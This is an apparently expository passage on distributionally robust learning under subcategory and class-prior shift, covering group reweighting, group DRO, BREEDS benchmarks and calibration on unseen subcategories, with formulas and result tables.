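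On odd and even MNIST digits, the classifier trained in this way had an error of 13.7%, close to the 13.3% of ERM, but its average cross-entropy loss was 0.68, compared with 0.31 for ERM. A model that answered 50/50 for every image would have a loss of 0.69, so most of the classifier's probabilities must have been close to one half, though usually on the correct side. This is sensible because, with a KL limit of 0.5, any classifier with an ordinary error above about 10% can face a target where it gets more than half of the examples wrong, and confidence on such a target only adds to the loss.

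The theorem about rankings does not apply when the final score is a continuous loss. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) describes a simulation with two classes, five features and 100 training examples, using the hinge loss, which grows with the size of a mistake. ERM had the lowest average loss without a distribution shift, and the most robust model had the lowest loss under large shifts. This is compatible with the theorem because two classifiers can make the same number of mistakes but of different sizes.

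### Reweighting whole groups

Hu and colleagues' remedy is to require that all examples in a group have the same weight. The groups are the latent categories described earlier, usually classes or subcategories, and the fixed-conditional assumption holds within each. If $w(z)=q(z)/p(z)$ is the weight of group $z$ and $R_z$ the classifier's error on it, the structural adversarial risk is

$$R_{\text{s-adv}}=\max_{w}\sum_z p(z)\,w(z)\,R_z,$$

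where the maximum runs over all non-negative weights with

$$\sum_z p(z)f(w(z))\le\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_z p(z)w(z)=1.$$

The worst-case error over groups is the highest error that can result from reweighting the groups while staying within a set distance of their original shares. Unlike the worst case over single examples, it depends on how the mistakes are distributed across groups. For example, two classifiers can both have an ordinary error of 14% on ten equally common digits. Classifier A has that error on every digit, while classifier B has an error of 10% on eight digits and 30% on the other two.

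| Score, with $\delta=0.5$ where it applies | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | 14% | 14% |
| Worst reweighting of single examples, KL | 57% | 57% |
| Worst reweighting of digits, Pearson | 14% | 19.7% |
| Worst reweighting of digits, KL | 14% | 23.2% |
| Error on the worst digit alone | 14% | 30% |

For the Pearson divergence, when $\delta$ is not too large, the score has a simple form:

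$$R_{\text{s-adv}}=R+\sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_z p(z)\,(R_z-R)^2}.$$

The second square root is the standard deviation of the group errors, weighted by group size. For classifier B, the error is 4 points below the average on eight digits and 16 points above it on the other two. The variance is $0.8\times 4^2+0.2\times 16^2=64$, so the standard deviation is 8 points. Multiplying by $\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.71$ gives 5.7 points, and adding this to the average error of 14% gives a score of 19.7%. In the mix that produces this score, the two hard digits make up 48% of the images, up from 20%.

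The formula no longer holds once the easiest groups have zero weight. For classifier B, that happens at $\delta=4$, when the two hard digits make up the entire target and the score is 30%. Increasing $\delta$ further can't raise the score, although the formula would give a higher value.

When the groups are subcategories, the worst mix can change the shares of the coarse classes as well as their make-up. If the hard digits are 3 and 5 and the task is to tell odd from even, the mix that gives 19.7% raises the share of odd digits from 50% to 68%. Hu and colleagues limit only the overall distance and don't hold the class priors fixed. A good score on their subcategory test therefore reflects some combination of resistance to subcategory changes within a class and to changes in class priors.

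Group-robust training minimizes the same quantity with a surrogate loss in place of the error. At each step, the algorithm calculates the average loss on each group, finds the group weights that maximize the weighted loss, and adjusts the model to reduce it. With the KL divergence, the weight of a group is proportional to $\exp(\text{loss}/\gamma)$, and a quick search finds the $\gamma$ that uses the full allowed distance. This adds almost no computation to training. For linear models, Hu and colleagues proved that the gap between the trained model and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/4}$ for $N$ training examples, so halving the gap at that rate takes sixteen times as much data.

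### What delta means

The number $\delta$ limits a divergence, so the change in class shares it permits depends on the number and size of the groups. The table gives the largest share that one of several equally sized groups can reach when $\delta=0.5$.

| Number of equal groups | Original share | Largest share, KL | Largest share, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 95% | 85% |
| 10 | 10% | 50% | 31% |
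| 26 | 3.8% | 34% | 17% |

A KL limit of 0.5 allows targets that consist almost entirely of one class if the source has two equal classes, but if it has ten, no class can have much more than half the data. The effect of the limit also depends on the original shares. In a two-class source, a class that starts at 10% can rise only to about 50%, as if it were one of ten equal classes. So a single $\delta$ applied to several datasets, or to the classes and then the subcategories of the same dataset, tests shifts of different severity.

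Shifting all the weight to one of $k$ equal groups requires a KL divergence of $\log k$, which is 0.69 for two groups, 2.3 for ten and 3.3 for twenty-six. A limit of 0.5 is therefore close to the maximum for two groups but far from it for twenty-six.

The worst mix also depends on the choice of divergence. Hu and colleagues point out that the Pearson divergence heavily penalizes large weights, so the worst mix spreads its extra weight over more groups, whereas the KL divergence lets it concentrate on a few. They suggest choosing according to how concentrated a shift the user expects. At $\delta=0.5$, the KL test is strictly harder, because the KL divergence is never more than $\log(1+\text{Pearson})$ and every mix within a Pearson distance of 0.5 is therefore within a KL distance of 0.41.

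Hu and colleagues recommend using cross-validation to estimate the ordinary error and the spread of group errors, then increasing $\delta$ until the balance between them is satisfactory. The chosen $\delta$ reflects how much ordinary accuracy the user would give up for more even errors. Cross-validation on the source can't estimate how far the target is likely to move, so a $\delta$ chosen this way doesn't account for that.

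### The 2018 experiments

Hu and colleagues tested class-prior shift on eight datasets and subcategory shift on the four that have enough classes to merge. The other four are UCI tables with two classes each and from 748 rows (blood) to 32,561 (adult). The merged tasks are the ones described earlier, with three kinds of ground in each merged class for satimage and thirteen letters in each for letter.

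They reduced the MNIST images and the newsgroup messages to 50 numerical features each. They trained only linear classifiers, penalized large coefficients, and chose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation. They compared ERM with example-robust training, which allows any reweighting of single examples, and with group-robust training. For both robust methods they used $\delta=0.5$, first with the KL divergence and then with the Pearson divergence. They averaged the results over 50 random splits into training and test data.

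They measured each classifier's error on each group in ordinary held-out data, then calculated the worst reweighting of those errors without drawing a shifted test set. This is legitimate for fixed classifiers, and it avoids the noise and repeated images that come with resampling. But the worst mix is calculated separately for each classifier, so two classifiers' scores on the same dataset may refer to different mixes. Chance differences between the groups' measured errors also raise the score. Suppose a classifier has a true error of 10% on each of ten groups, and each error is measured on 100 examples. The measured errors will have a standard error of 3 points, and the Pearson score will be about 12%, although the true error is 10% for every mix. This bias shrinks as the groups grow.

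The next table gives the results for class-prior shift with the KL divergence, in percent. "Worst" is the structural adversarial risk.

| Dataset | ERM, ordinary | ERM, worst | Example-robust, ordinary | Example-robust, worst | Group-robust, ordinary | Group-robust, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blood | 22.4 | 62.3 | 26.7 | 53.5 | 33.4 | 36.7 |
| adult | 15.3 | 30.4 | 15.4 | 30.4 | 18.7 | 19.1 |
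| fourclass | 24.0 | 36.9 | 25.7 | 38.0 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| phishing | 6.1 | 7.6 | 6.4 | 8.2 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 28.9 | 44.1 | 30.6 | 45.0 | 34.7 | 40.0 |
| satimage | 25.2 | 39.5 | 30.8 | 47.9 | 32.2 | 39.6 |
| letter | 14.3 | 36.6 | 15.2 | 34.7 | 19.3 | 22.5 |
| MNIST | 10.0 | 14.4 | 11.5 | 15.9 | 12.7 | 13.8 |

The corresponding results for subcategory shift are:

| Dataset | ERM, ordinary | ERM, worst | Example-robust, ordinary | Example-robust, worst | Group-robust, ordinary | Group-robust, worst |
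|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 19.0 | 35.6 | 20.6 | 37.8 | 23.3 | 31.1 |
| satimage | 36.4 | 62.1 | 44.2 | 66.2 | 40.7 | 50.5 |
| letter | 17.5 | 52.1 | 28.0 | 60.1 | 34.2 | 43.0 |
| MNIST | 13.3 | 22.6 | 13.7 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 19.9 |

Group-robust training lowered the worst-case error in eleven of the twelve comparisons, all except satimage with class priors. Some gains were large. On adult, the worst-case error fell from 30.4% to 19.1%, only 0.4 points above the ordinary error, so the classifier must have been almost equally accurate on both classes. Example-robust training had a higher ordinary error than ERM every time and a higher worst-case error in nine of the twelve comparisons. In theory it should have done about as well as ERM on the source. Hu and colleagues suggest that its sensitivity to outliers may explain the poor results.

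Group-robust training gives a higher ordinary error than ERM in every case but phishing. On letter with merged classes, the error almost doubled, from 17.5% to 34.2%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how far the target moves, and the published figures allow an estimate of the break-even point. If the target moves gradually from the source mix to the worst mix for ERM, the error of each fixed classifier changes linearly, and the group-robust classifier's error at the far end is no higher than its own worst-case score. On letter, the group-robust classifier therefore catches up with ERM when the target has moved 65% of the way, at the latest. The corresponding limits are 60% for MNIST, 49% for 20 Newsgroups and 27% for satimage. With class priors on MNIST, where group-robust training lowered the worst-case error by 0.6 points and raised the source error by 2.7, the limit is 82%. For smaller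 shifts than these, ERM may well be the better choice.

Satimage has the lowest of these limits for subcategory shift, but its group-robust classifier had a worst-case error of 50.5%, and a coin toss has an error of 50% on any mix of two classes. The 11.6-point gain over ERM therefore only took the classifier from worse than chance to about chance. Its worst-case surrogate loss was 0.69, the same as for a constant 50/50 answer, although it still made useful decisions on the source, with an error of 40.7%. On letter, the worst-case loss was 0.68 and the worst-case error was 43.0%, only 7 points better than a coin toss. These results are poor partly because merging unrelated classes gives a linear model a task it cannot do well.

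With the Pearson divergence, the results were mostly similar, but the gains were smaller. In the subcategory tests, the worst-case error fell from 29.2% to 27.3% on 20 Newsgroups, from 53.9% to 47.0% on satimage and from 20.0% to 18.6% on MNIST, but it rose from 38.0% to 38.9% on letter. The decomposition shows that the classifier for letter became less sensitive to the mix, since the standard deviation of the group errors fell from about 29 points to 22. However, the ordinary error rose from 17.4% to 23.1%, which outweighed that improvement. Letter had shown a 9-point gain with the KL divergence, so the apparent benefit of group-robust training on this dataset depends on which divergence defines the worst case.

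### Training for the test

Hu and colleagues trained and scored the group-robust classifier with the same groups, divergence and $\delta$. The training objective differed from the score only in using a surrogate loss on training data instead of counting errors on held-out data. ERM had no information about the groups or the permitted shifts. It is therefore unsurprising that the group-robust classifier usually scored better, and Hu and colleagues call the result "expected".

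Reducing the worst-case surrogate loss did not always reduce the worst-case error. With class priors on satimage, group-robust training reduced the loss from 1.41 to 1.38 but left the error unchanged. In the Pearson test on letter, it reduced the loss from 0.74 to 0.66, but the error rose. The clearest failure was example-robust training, which had the lowest worst-case loss of the three methods on every dataset when the worst case covered all reweightings of single examples, but did not have a lower error as a result. Since a lower loss did not guarantee a lower error, the experiments provide evidence that, when whole groups share a weight, a lower worst-case loss in training usually leads to a lower worst-case error on new data from the same source.

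Hu and colleagues don't test what happens when the user chooses the wrong groups or the wrong $\delta$. A user might train for changes in the mix of digits and then meet a change in the mix of writers, or prepare for a much smaller shift than the one that occurs. They could have tested this on their own benchmarks by training with one $\delta$ or grouping and scoring with another. Their experiments also leave open whether such gains carry over to recorded shifts, since all their data came from the source.

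### What later methods kept and changed

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, took over the idea of reweighting known groups but dropped $\delta$. Their method, group DRO, allows any mixture of the groups. The error is a weighted average of the group errors, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the worst group:

$$\max_{q}\sum_z q(z)R_z=\max_z R_z.$$

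The score becomes the error on the worst group, which is 30% for classifier B in the earlier example. This avoids the problem of the same $\delta$ meaning different things on different datasets, but a group with a handful of members counts as much as one with thousands, however unlikely it is to dominate the target distribution.

Most later work has followed this choice. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) includes a limit on the change in group shares in its general formula, but sets it to infinity on the grounds that researchers in this area usually assume no reliable knowledge of the target's shares. The paper recommends a finite limit when there is reason to expect only a small change. It also allows limited changes within each group, which relaxes the fixed-conditional assumption that Hu and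 colleagues and Sagawa and colleagues had both kept. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) groups patients by the combination of medical tests they have had, and its objective is again the loss on the worst group.

A few researchers have kept the limit but used it for other purposes. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) uses it only for evaluation, calculating a fixed model's expected loss when a chosen part of the data distribution changes in the worst way possible within a given radius. In *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020) trained a single classifier for a broad family of class-prior shifts, to avoid collecting target examples and retraining for every new target. They report significant improvements over several baselines on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a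 much larger collection of photographs.

Sagawa and colleagues also replaced the linear models with large neural networks, which can fit their training data almost perfectly. When they do, the training loss is close to zero on every group, so reweighting the groups barely changes the objective. Hu and colleagues' linear models did not have this problem because they could not fit all the training data, and the weights determined where they made mistakes.

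The 2019 experiments used groups that combine a class with a misleading attribute. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to predict a celebrity's hair colour, and the attribute is gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to predict whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and the attribute is the presence of negation words. With standard settings, group DRO left accuracy on the worst group at 41.1% on CelebA and raised it only from 65.7% to 66.4% on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds it rose from 60.0% to 76.9%, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the results as showing no improvement.

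The results changed when Sagawa and colleagues prevented the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.6% for group DRO and 21.3% for ERM. But the penalty itself had lowered ERM's accuracy from 60.0%, so most of that gap is not a gain over ordinary practice. They also provide a fairer comparison that gives each method its best settings and includes upweighting, a simpler method that samples every group equally often during training.

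| Worst-group accuracy, best settings | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, upweighting accounts for most of the improvement, and group DRO adds 3.4 and 5.6 points. On MultiNLI, only group DRO helps. Hu and colleagues had no upweighting baseline, so their experiments can't separate the benefit of searching for the worst mix from that of giving small or difficult groups more weight. Sagawa and colleagues proved that for convex problems such as Hu's, under mild conditions, the robust solution also minimizes the ordinary loss for some fixed mix of the groups, but nobody knows which mix without first solving the robust problem. For neural networks, there may be no such mix.

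Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, found that mixes other than equal shares can also work well. In a theoretical model with four groups, a classifier trained on equal shares reached 92.1% accuracy on balanced test data, and a tenth of the many other mixes they tried reached at least 91.8%. They name two usual scores for subcategory shift, the accuracy on the worst group and the plain average of the group accuracies. The average describes a single target in which all groups are equally common, so it requires no search for the worst mix.

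Researchers have mostly continued to train and score classifiers on the same groups. Sagawa and colleagues trained for the worst group, chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, and reported worst-group accuracy. The training and scoring groups match less closely when the training algorithm has to guess the groups. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) kept the coarse classes and subcategories but hid the subcategory labels. They trained a network on the coarse classes, clustered the training examples by the network's internal features, and used the clusters as groups for robust training. Accuracy on the worst true subcategory rose by up to 22 points compared with standard training. This is stronger evidence than a gain on the groups used in training, because the clusters could have missed the subcategories that mattered.

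*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) applies group DRO with estimated groups to large pretrained models for tables. It uses a correction from Sagawa and colleagues that gives small groups extra emphasis because models overfit them more easily. *ProME* (2026) also trains without group labels but uses them in the validation set to choose among models, so a researcher following that procedure still has to know, before deployment, which groups the final test will compare.

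## Leaving subcategories out of the training data

The robust methods described so far prepare a classifier for targets in which familiar subcategories become more or less common, but they don't cover unseen-subcategory shift. A researcher can turn a source with few 9s into a target with many by giving each 9 more weight, but if the source has no 9s, there is nothing to reweight. Computing the weight $w(z)=q(z)/p(z)$ would require dividing by zero, and both the KL and the Pearson divergence are infinite, so no finite limit $\delta$ admits such a target.

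The fixed-conditional assumption doesn't help either, because knowing that 9s look the same in source and target is no use if the classifier has never trained on a 9. Suppose the classifier learns "odd" from 1, 3, 5 and 7 and "even" from the five even digits. A rule that labels every 9 odd and a rule that labels every 9 even can make the same mistakes on the source data, so source data can't be used to tell which rule is right. In practice, the label the classifier gives a 9 depends on which training digits it resembles. A handwritten 9 often looks like a 4, which is even, so the classifier could easily get most of the 9s wrong.

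A classifier that learns "dog" from poodles and terriers has a better chance of recognizing Dalmatians, because dogs share visible features that most other animals lack. The choice of coarse classes therefore matters much more when subcategories are left out of training than when only their mix changes. Hu and colleagues' arbitrary grouping of letters was good enough for testing a change of mix. But if they had withheld one letter from training, its shape would not have indicated its class, and any classifier would have had to guess.

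### Transfer learning with some target data

Giving the classifier some data from the target can make the problem easier. In *Boosting for Transfer Learning*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2007) considered a user with many labelled examples from an old task and a few from a new one. Their method, TrAdaBoost, extends boosting, which trains a series of simple classifiers and reweights the examples after each one. TrAdaBoost raises the weight of new examples that a classifier gets wrong, as ordinary boosting would, but lowers the weight of old examples it gets wrong, assuming they don't fit the new task. Dai and colleagues report that the method can produce an accurate model even when there are too few new examples to train one on those alone.

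ADAPT's *Reproduction of the TrAdaBoost experiments*, which accompanies a software library, attempts to repeat two of the tests. One uses descriptions of mushrooms from 23 species, and the other uses 20 Newsgroups. The newsgroups suit this kind of test because their names form a hierarchy. For example, a researcher could train a classifier to tell "rec" from "talk" using the "rec" groups on cars and motorcycles, then test it on the groups on baseball and hockey. Messages about cars and messages about baseball have little vocabulary in common, so even a few labelled messages about baseball could help a lot. But once the training data include labelled examples of a subcategory, that subcategory is rare in the data rather than absent. Good performance then shows that the method uses a few labels efficiently, but doesn't show that it can work without them.

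*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2020) uses no labels from the target. In positive-unlabelled learning, the training data consist of labelled examples of one class, the positives, and unlabelled examples of both. Most methods assume the labelled positives are typical of the positives in the target. Hammoudeh and Lowd let the positive class change completely, as when spammers replace one kind of spam with another, but require the negative class to stay the same. They also assume the user has unlabelled data from both source and target and knows the share of positives in each.

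Fixing the negative class makes the new positives identifiable by subtraction. If $\pi$ is the share of positives in the target, $q(x)$ the distribution of all target examples and $p_-(x)$ the distribution of negatives, then the distribution $q_+(x)$ of the new positives satisfies

$$\pi\,q_+(x) = q(x) - (1-\pi)\,p_-(x).$$

Suppose 30% of the new mail is spam, and a phrase occurs in 5% of ordinary messages and 26% of all the new mail. Ordinary messages make up 70% of the new mail, so they account for $0.7\times 5 = 3.5$ of the 26 percentage points. The other 22.5 points must come from spam, so $22.5/30 = 75\%$ of the new spam contains the phrase. This calculation requires no labelled examples of the new spam.

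The user has no labelled negatives, so Hammoudeh and Lowd first train a classifier on the labelled positives and the unlabelled source data to estimate how likely each source example is to be negative. They weight the source examples by these probabilities to create a substitute for a labelled negative set, then compare it with the target data to train the final classifier. The method treats everything unfamiliar as positive, so if ordinary mail also changes, for example because many people subscribe to a new newsletter, it will tend to classify the newsletter as spam. Hammoudeh and Lowd acknowledge that learning is impossible without further data or assumptions when both classes can change arbitrarily.

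Hammoudeh and Lowd's baseline is an earlier method that reweights the source examples by the ratio of target to source density. It requires the source to cover everything in the target's positive class, so it fails in principle when the positives are entirely new. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that their own methods are effective on many datasets, including some where the old and new positives don't overlap at all.

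### Withholding subcategories completely

A stricter test gives the classifier no target data, labelled or unlabelled. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) describes such a test on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 coarse classes of five. The researchers withheld one, two, three or four subcategories from every coarse class, trained a network to predict the coarse class from the rest, and averaged the results over the four settings. The error was 13.2% on familiar subcategories and 59.7% on withheld ones. Random guessing would give an error of 95%, so some of what the network learned carried over to the withheld subcategories, but it still misclassified most of their images.

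Some of that error comes from the way CIFAR-100 groups its classes. It has two coarse classes for vehicles, one with trains and buses and the other with streetcars and tractors. Streetcars look like trains, so a network that has never seen a streetcar may put it in the trains' class. The average also combines results from training sets of different sizes, because withholding four of five subcategories removes four-fifths of the images as well as most of the variety.

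The 2018 paper also introduced Icons-50, a collection of 10,000 icons in 50 classes, and withheld 50 subcategories from training, such as ducks from the bird class. Three networks classified between 57.5% and 60.0% of the withheld icons correctly. The same networks scored 97% to 98% when the withheld images were other versions of icons in the training set, which the researchers took as evidence that the networks had enough training data. That test is rather easy, since two versions of one company's football icon can be almost identical.

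In the later version, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) tested networks on ImageNet. The standard dataset, ImageNet-1K, has a thousand classes and is part of a larger collection, ImageNet-22K. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose 25 broad types, such as "bird", "vehicle" and "fungus". They took networks already trained on ImageNet-1K and retrained only the last layer, which turns internal features into class scores, to predict the broad types. The seen subcategories came from ImageNet-1K, and the unseen ones were classes of the same broad types that occur only in the larger collection. Accuracy was noticeably lower on the unseen subcategories and followed almost the same trend for every network design, so none stood out as especially good at this task.

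### How BREEDS builds its tasks

*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) turned the idea into a set of standard benchmarks, which other researchers later reused while also changing the class shares. The benchmarks needed coarse classes whose members look alike, but ImageNet's existing hierarchy comes from WordNet, a database of English words that groups them by meaning rather than by what the objects look like. Umbrellas and roofs are both "coverings", for example. The levels of the hierarchy are also uneven, since the branch for "dog" is 25 times as large as the one for "cat". Some classes have several parents, so the coarse classes can overlap.

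Santurkar and colleagues repaired the hierarchy by hand. They deleted abstract nodes such as "covering", collapsed redundant ones, inserted dummy nodes to bring categories of similar breadth to the same level, and gave each class a single parent. They also removed some ImageNet classes that didn't fit anywhere. Once the hierarchy is in place, a program can generate a task in three steps:

1. Choose a depth in the hierarchy. Each node at that depth becomes a coarse class.
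2. Draw the same number of ImageNet classes at random from each coarse class, leaving out any coarse class that has too few.
3. Split these subcategories at random into two equal halves, one for the source and one for the target.

The source and target have the same coarse classes but no subcategories in common. In the Living-17 task, for instance, a network learns "dog" from bloodhounds and Pekinese and is tested on Great Pyrenees and papillons. All the images come from ImageNet, so differences in how people collected the photographs should have little effect on the result.

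Santurkar and colleagues made four tasks, two from the whole hierarchy and one each from its living and non-living branches. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image network. The last column gives its accuracy after they retrained only its last layer on labelled images from the target.

| Task | Coarse classes | Subcategories per class, source + target | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Target accuracy, last layer retrained |
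|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 13 | 10 + 10 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
| Entity-30 | 30 | 4 + 4 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% |
| Living-17 | 17 | 2 + 2 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% |
| Non-living-26 | 26 | 2 + 2 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% |

Accuracy fell by 29 to 46 points from source to target across the four tasks. Networks that were more accurate on the source usually kept a larger fraction of their accuracy on the target, so improvements on the source partly carried over. The four drops are hard to compare because the tasks differ in the number of classes, the breadth of each class and the amount of training data.

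Retraining the last layer on labelled images of the target subcategories recovered between 58% and 81% of the lost accuracy. The features must contain much of the information needed to classify these subcategories, even though the original last layer didn't use it correctly. Networks trained entirely on the target did better still, so the features could have been better. These results don't show how to choose a good last layer without labelled target images. Santurkar and colleagues also picked the learning rate for retraining from 13 values according to test accuracy, which makes the recovery look slightly better than it was.

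Several training methods designed for other kinds of robustness did little to reduce the drop in accuracy. On ResNet-18, a smaller network, erasing random blocks of the training images raised target accuracy on Entity-13 from 61.5% to 62.8%, while adding random noise lowered it to 47.9%. The main measure for these methods was relative accuracy, the target accuracy divided by the source accuracy, which can rise even when target accuracy falls. Under one setting of adversarial training, in which small deliberate changes to the images try to mislead the network, ResNet-50's relative accuracy on Entity-30 rose from 57.3% with ordinary training to 58.9%. Its target accuracy fell slightly, to 51.0%, and the ratio rose only because source accuracy fell by more.

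### The human comparison

A large drop in accuracy would mean little if the task were impossible, so Santurkar and colleagues asked paid online annotators to do a version of it. Each annotator saw 20 source images from each of two unnamed coarse classes, then sorted 12 new images into the two groups. The annotators did only slightly worse on target images than on source images, and on Entity-30 and Living-17 the difference was within the margin of error. They also did better on these tasks than on similar ones built from the unrepaired WordNet hierarchy. On the same kind of two-way choice, the best network did better than the annotators on source images but worse on target images.

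The study hid the names so that annotators would rely on the images instead of what they already knew. But somebody who sees a group of bloodhounds and Pekinese will recognize them as dogs, and has probably seen a papillon before. Few of the target subcategories would have been as new to the annotators as they were to the network. The study is therefore good evidence that the coarse classes make visual sense, but weaker evidence about whether people can classify kinds of objects they have never encountered.

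Sorting images into two groups is also much easier than choosing among 30 classes. Each coarse class was paired with only three others, chosen at random, and a random pair is more likely to be easy to tell apart, like dogs and beetles, than similar, like dogs and wolves. The small human drop should therefore not be compared with the 38-point drop on Entity-30, which is why Santurkar and colleagues also tested the network on pairs.

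### The effect of the split

The size of the accuracy drop depends heavily on which subcategories are in the source and which are in the target. Santurkar and colleagues tested this by replacing the random splits with deliberate ones. In a friendly split, source and target subcategories share a parent in the hierarchy, so each target subcategory has close relatives in the source. In a harsh split, they come from different branches. Accuracy on the source stayed about the same, but the drop was much larger with harsh splits than with friendly ones. After they retrained the last layer, accuracy on the target was similar for all the splits.

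A BREEDS score therefore depends on the particular split as well as the network. The published margins of error don't include variation between splits. For ResNet-50 on Living-17, the margin is ±2.4 points, about what chance variation among 1,700 test images would produce. But the target has only 34 subcategories. If accuracy varied between them with a standard deviation of 30 points, a new random draw would typically change the average by about 5 points. Two networks tested on the same split are easier to compare because their scores cover the same easy and difficult subcategories.

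The published lists show how much difficulty varies within a single task. In Entity-30, the network learns "fruit" from strawberries, pineapples, jackfruit and Granny Smith apples, and the target's fruits are buckeyes, corn, ears of cereal and acorns. Botanists count all of these as fruits, but they look nothing like the ones in the source. The "footwear" class in the same task has a swimsuit category (maillot) in the source and knee pads and Christmas stockings in the target. Errors on such images may reflect WordNet's groupings more than the network's ability to generalize.

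Other target subcategories are nearly the same as ones in the source. Non-living-26 has laptops in the source and notebook computers in the target. In Entity-13, "produce" includes corn in the source and ears in the target, many of which are presumably ears of corn. The random split is as likely to separate near-duplicates as it is to separate dissimilar subcategories, such as apples and acorns.

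Odd cases like "fruit" don't explain the overall result. Each of the 30 coarse classes in Entity-30 makes up a thirtieth of the target data, so getting every fruit wrong would lower accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points, but accuracy fell by 38. Santurkar and colleagues found that the drop varied widely between coarse classes. They could not tell whether this was because some classes were broader or because the networks were more sensitive to changes in them.

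### Confidence on unseen subcategories

A classifier that makes more mistakes on unfamiliar subcategories would be less dangerous if it were also less confident about them, because users could then ignore its low-confidence answers. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, August 2026) examined whether confidence does fall, using the 25 broad types from Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet test, two of the BREEDS tasks, CIFAR-100 and iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. For iNaturalist, the coarse classes were 25 biological orders, with 3,427 species in the source data and another 3,427 held out.

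They took the highest class probability as the network's confidence and measured calibration by sorting the predictions into 15 bins by confidence. The expected calibration error is the average difference between accuracy and confidence across the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{15}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\big|.$$

The results for ResNet-50, in percent, were:

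| Dataset | Accuracy, seen | Accuracy, unseen | Confidence, seen | Confidence, unseen | Calibration error, seen | Calibration error, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 types | 91.0 | 60.7 | 93.4 | 82.3 | 2.5 | 21.7 |
| Living-17 | 89.2 | 56.8 | 93.4 | 84.4 | 4.5 | 27.6 |
| Non-living-26 | 84.0 | 45.3 | 88.1 | 71.8 | 4.4 | 26.5 |
| iNaturalist | 76.2 | 63.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 10.3 | 19.3 |

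Accuracy fell much further than confidence on every dataset, and Su and colleagues found the same with the four other network designs they tried. Their accuracies on Living-17 are close to those in BREEDS six years earlier. On Non-living-26, accuracy fell by about 39 points, compared with 46 in BREEDS, possibly because they trained for fewer passes through the data.

Networks are often overconfident under other kinds of distribution shift too, so Su and colleagues compared unseen subcategories with artificially degraded images. They applied 15 corruptions, such as noise and blur, to images of familiar subcategories and found the severity at which each corruption lowered accuracy as much as the unseen subcategories did. At that severity, the corruptions reduced confidence by 17.3 points on average across the four datasets in the table, whereas unseen subcategories reduced it by 9.9. On iNaturalist,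 they could match only 3 of the 15 corruptions, because the others lowered accuracy too much even in their mildest form.

Recalibrating the networks helped only partly. Temperature scaling tuned on seen subcategories reduced the calibration error on unseen ones from 21.7 to 17.8 points on ImageNet and from 19.3 to 8.3 on iNaturalist. Tuning the temperature on the unseen subcategories instead reduced their error to between 2 and 5 points, but raised the error on seen ones to about 10. Using both temperatures would require knowing which images show an unseen subcategory, and low confidence does not identify those images well. A threshold that flagged the 5% of seen images with the lowest confidence flagged only 12% to 16% of the unseen images on the ImageNet-based tasks and 6% on iNaturalist.

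The number of subcategories in the source made a large difference. In the test with 25 ImageNet types, accuracy on "dog", which had 117 subcategories in the source, fell only from 98.7% to 96.0%, while accuracy on "big cat", which had three, fell from 96.0% to 5.3%. "Cat" is a separate class in this test, so the network may have assigned many of the unfamiliar big cats to it. Across the 25 types, the networks were generally less overconfident on unseen subcategories when the source had more subcategories of that type, with a rank correlation of −0.82.

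That correlation could partly reflect the number of images, since more subcategories usually means more training data. Su and colleagues therefore trained networks on one to four subcategories per type while keeping the number of images per type fixed. Accuracy on unseen subcategories rose from 26.1% with one subcategory to 35.9%, 44.4% and 45.8% with two, three and four. The gap in calibration error between seen and unseen subcategories shrank from 30.6 to 22.6 points. This is stronger evidence that variety itself helps, and it is also relevant to the old CIFAR-100 experiment, where variety and the number of images changed together. All the main results come from a single training run on a fixed split. A second run gave similar results, but it used the same subcategories, so we can't tell from it how much the results depend on the split.

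### What a pretrained network has already seen

All of these tests require that the network has not been trained on the held-out subcategories. This is easy to ensure when a network starts from random weights and trains only on the source data, as in BREEDS and the main experiments of Su and colleagues. It is harder with a pretrained network, because the large image collection used for pretraining may have included them.

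| Test | Pretraining | Held-out subcategories in the pretraining classes? |
|---|---|---|
| BREEDS, 2020 | None | No |
| Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019 | ImageNet-1K | No, they occur only in ImageNet-22K |
| Su and colleagues, main experiments, 2026 | None | No |
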